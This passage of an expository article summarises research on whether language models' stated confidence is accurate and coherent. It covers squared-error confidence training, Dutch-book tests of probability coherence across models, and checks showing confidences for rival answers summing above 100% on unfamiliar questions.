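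On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was therefore highly confident about many questions it consistently got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence went back to tracking consistency. Across all test questions, confidence tended to be closer to consistency the further a question was from the training data.

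Yax and colleagues explain this by comparing two ways a model can judge its own answers. It can assess how settled an answer is on any subject, but this doesn't distinguish firmly held false beliefs from true ones. It can also learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer could, but this knowledge doesn't extend far beyond the questions it has seen. A squared-error loss rewards both. On unfamiliar subjects, the resulting number may express fairly honestly how settled the answer is and still mislead anyone who reads it as the chance that the answer is right.

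### Probabilities that don't add up

Coherence is the easiest of the three criteria to test, because the test requires neither the right answers nor access to the model's internal activity. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the chances of various changes in stock prices, with each question in a separate session. One model gave 40.0% to a small fall, 38.3% to a small rise, and 81.7% to either, although the first two add up to only 78.3%. Someone who bet on the small fall, on the small rise, and against the combined event at the model's odds, with each winning bet paying a dollar, would gain about 3.3 cents whatever happened.

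Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which is 1.1 cents here. This also means that any coherent set of probabilities differs from at least one of the three reported ones by at least 1.1 percentage points. Across models, the average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in coherence. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make incoherence ten times worse.

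Such numbers can't all be honest reports of one coherent belief, although the model may have formed a new belief in each session. Coherence also seems to be separate from whether a model's actions match its words. Yamin and colleagues checked whether the risk a model stated for a patient equalled the average of the risks it stated for different values of a further attribute, weighted by how likely it considered each value. The models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

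Damani and colleagues applied a similar check to models trained with RLCR. They sampled several replies to the same question and averaged the stated confidence for each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, these averages should not total more than 100%. If a model averages 70% for Lyon and 60% for Marseille, the total is 130%, so at least one figure must be too high, even if nobody knows the right answer.

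On HotpotQA, the dataset used for training, the model's confidences in different answers to the same question added up to nearly 100%. On unfamiliar questions the total exceeded 100%, though by less than after training with a correctness reward alone. Random variation is unlikely to explain the excess, because the model's confidence usually changed little when it analysed the same answer several times. The Brier reward grades one answer at a time, so it lowers the total only by making each confidence more accurate, and the model was still overconfident on unfamiliar questions.
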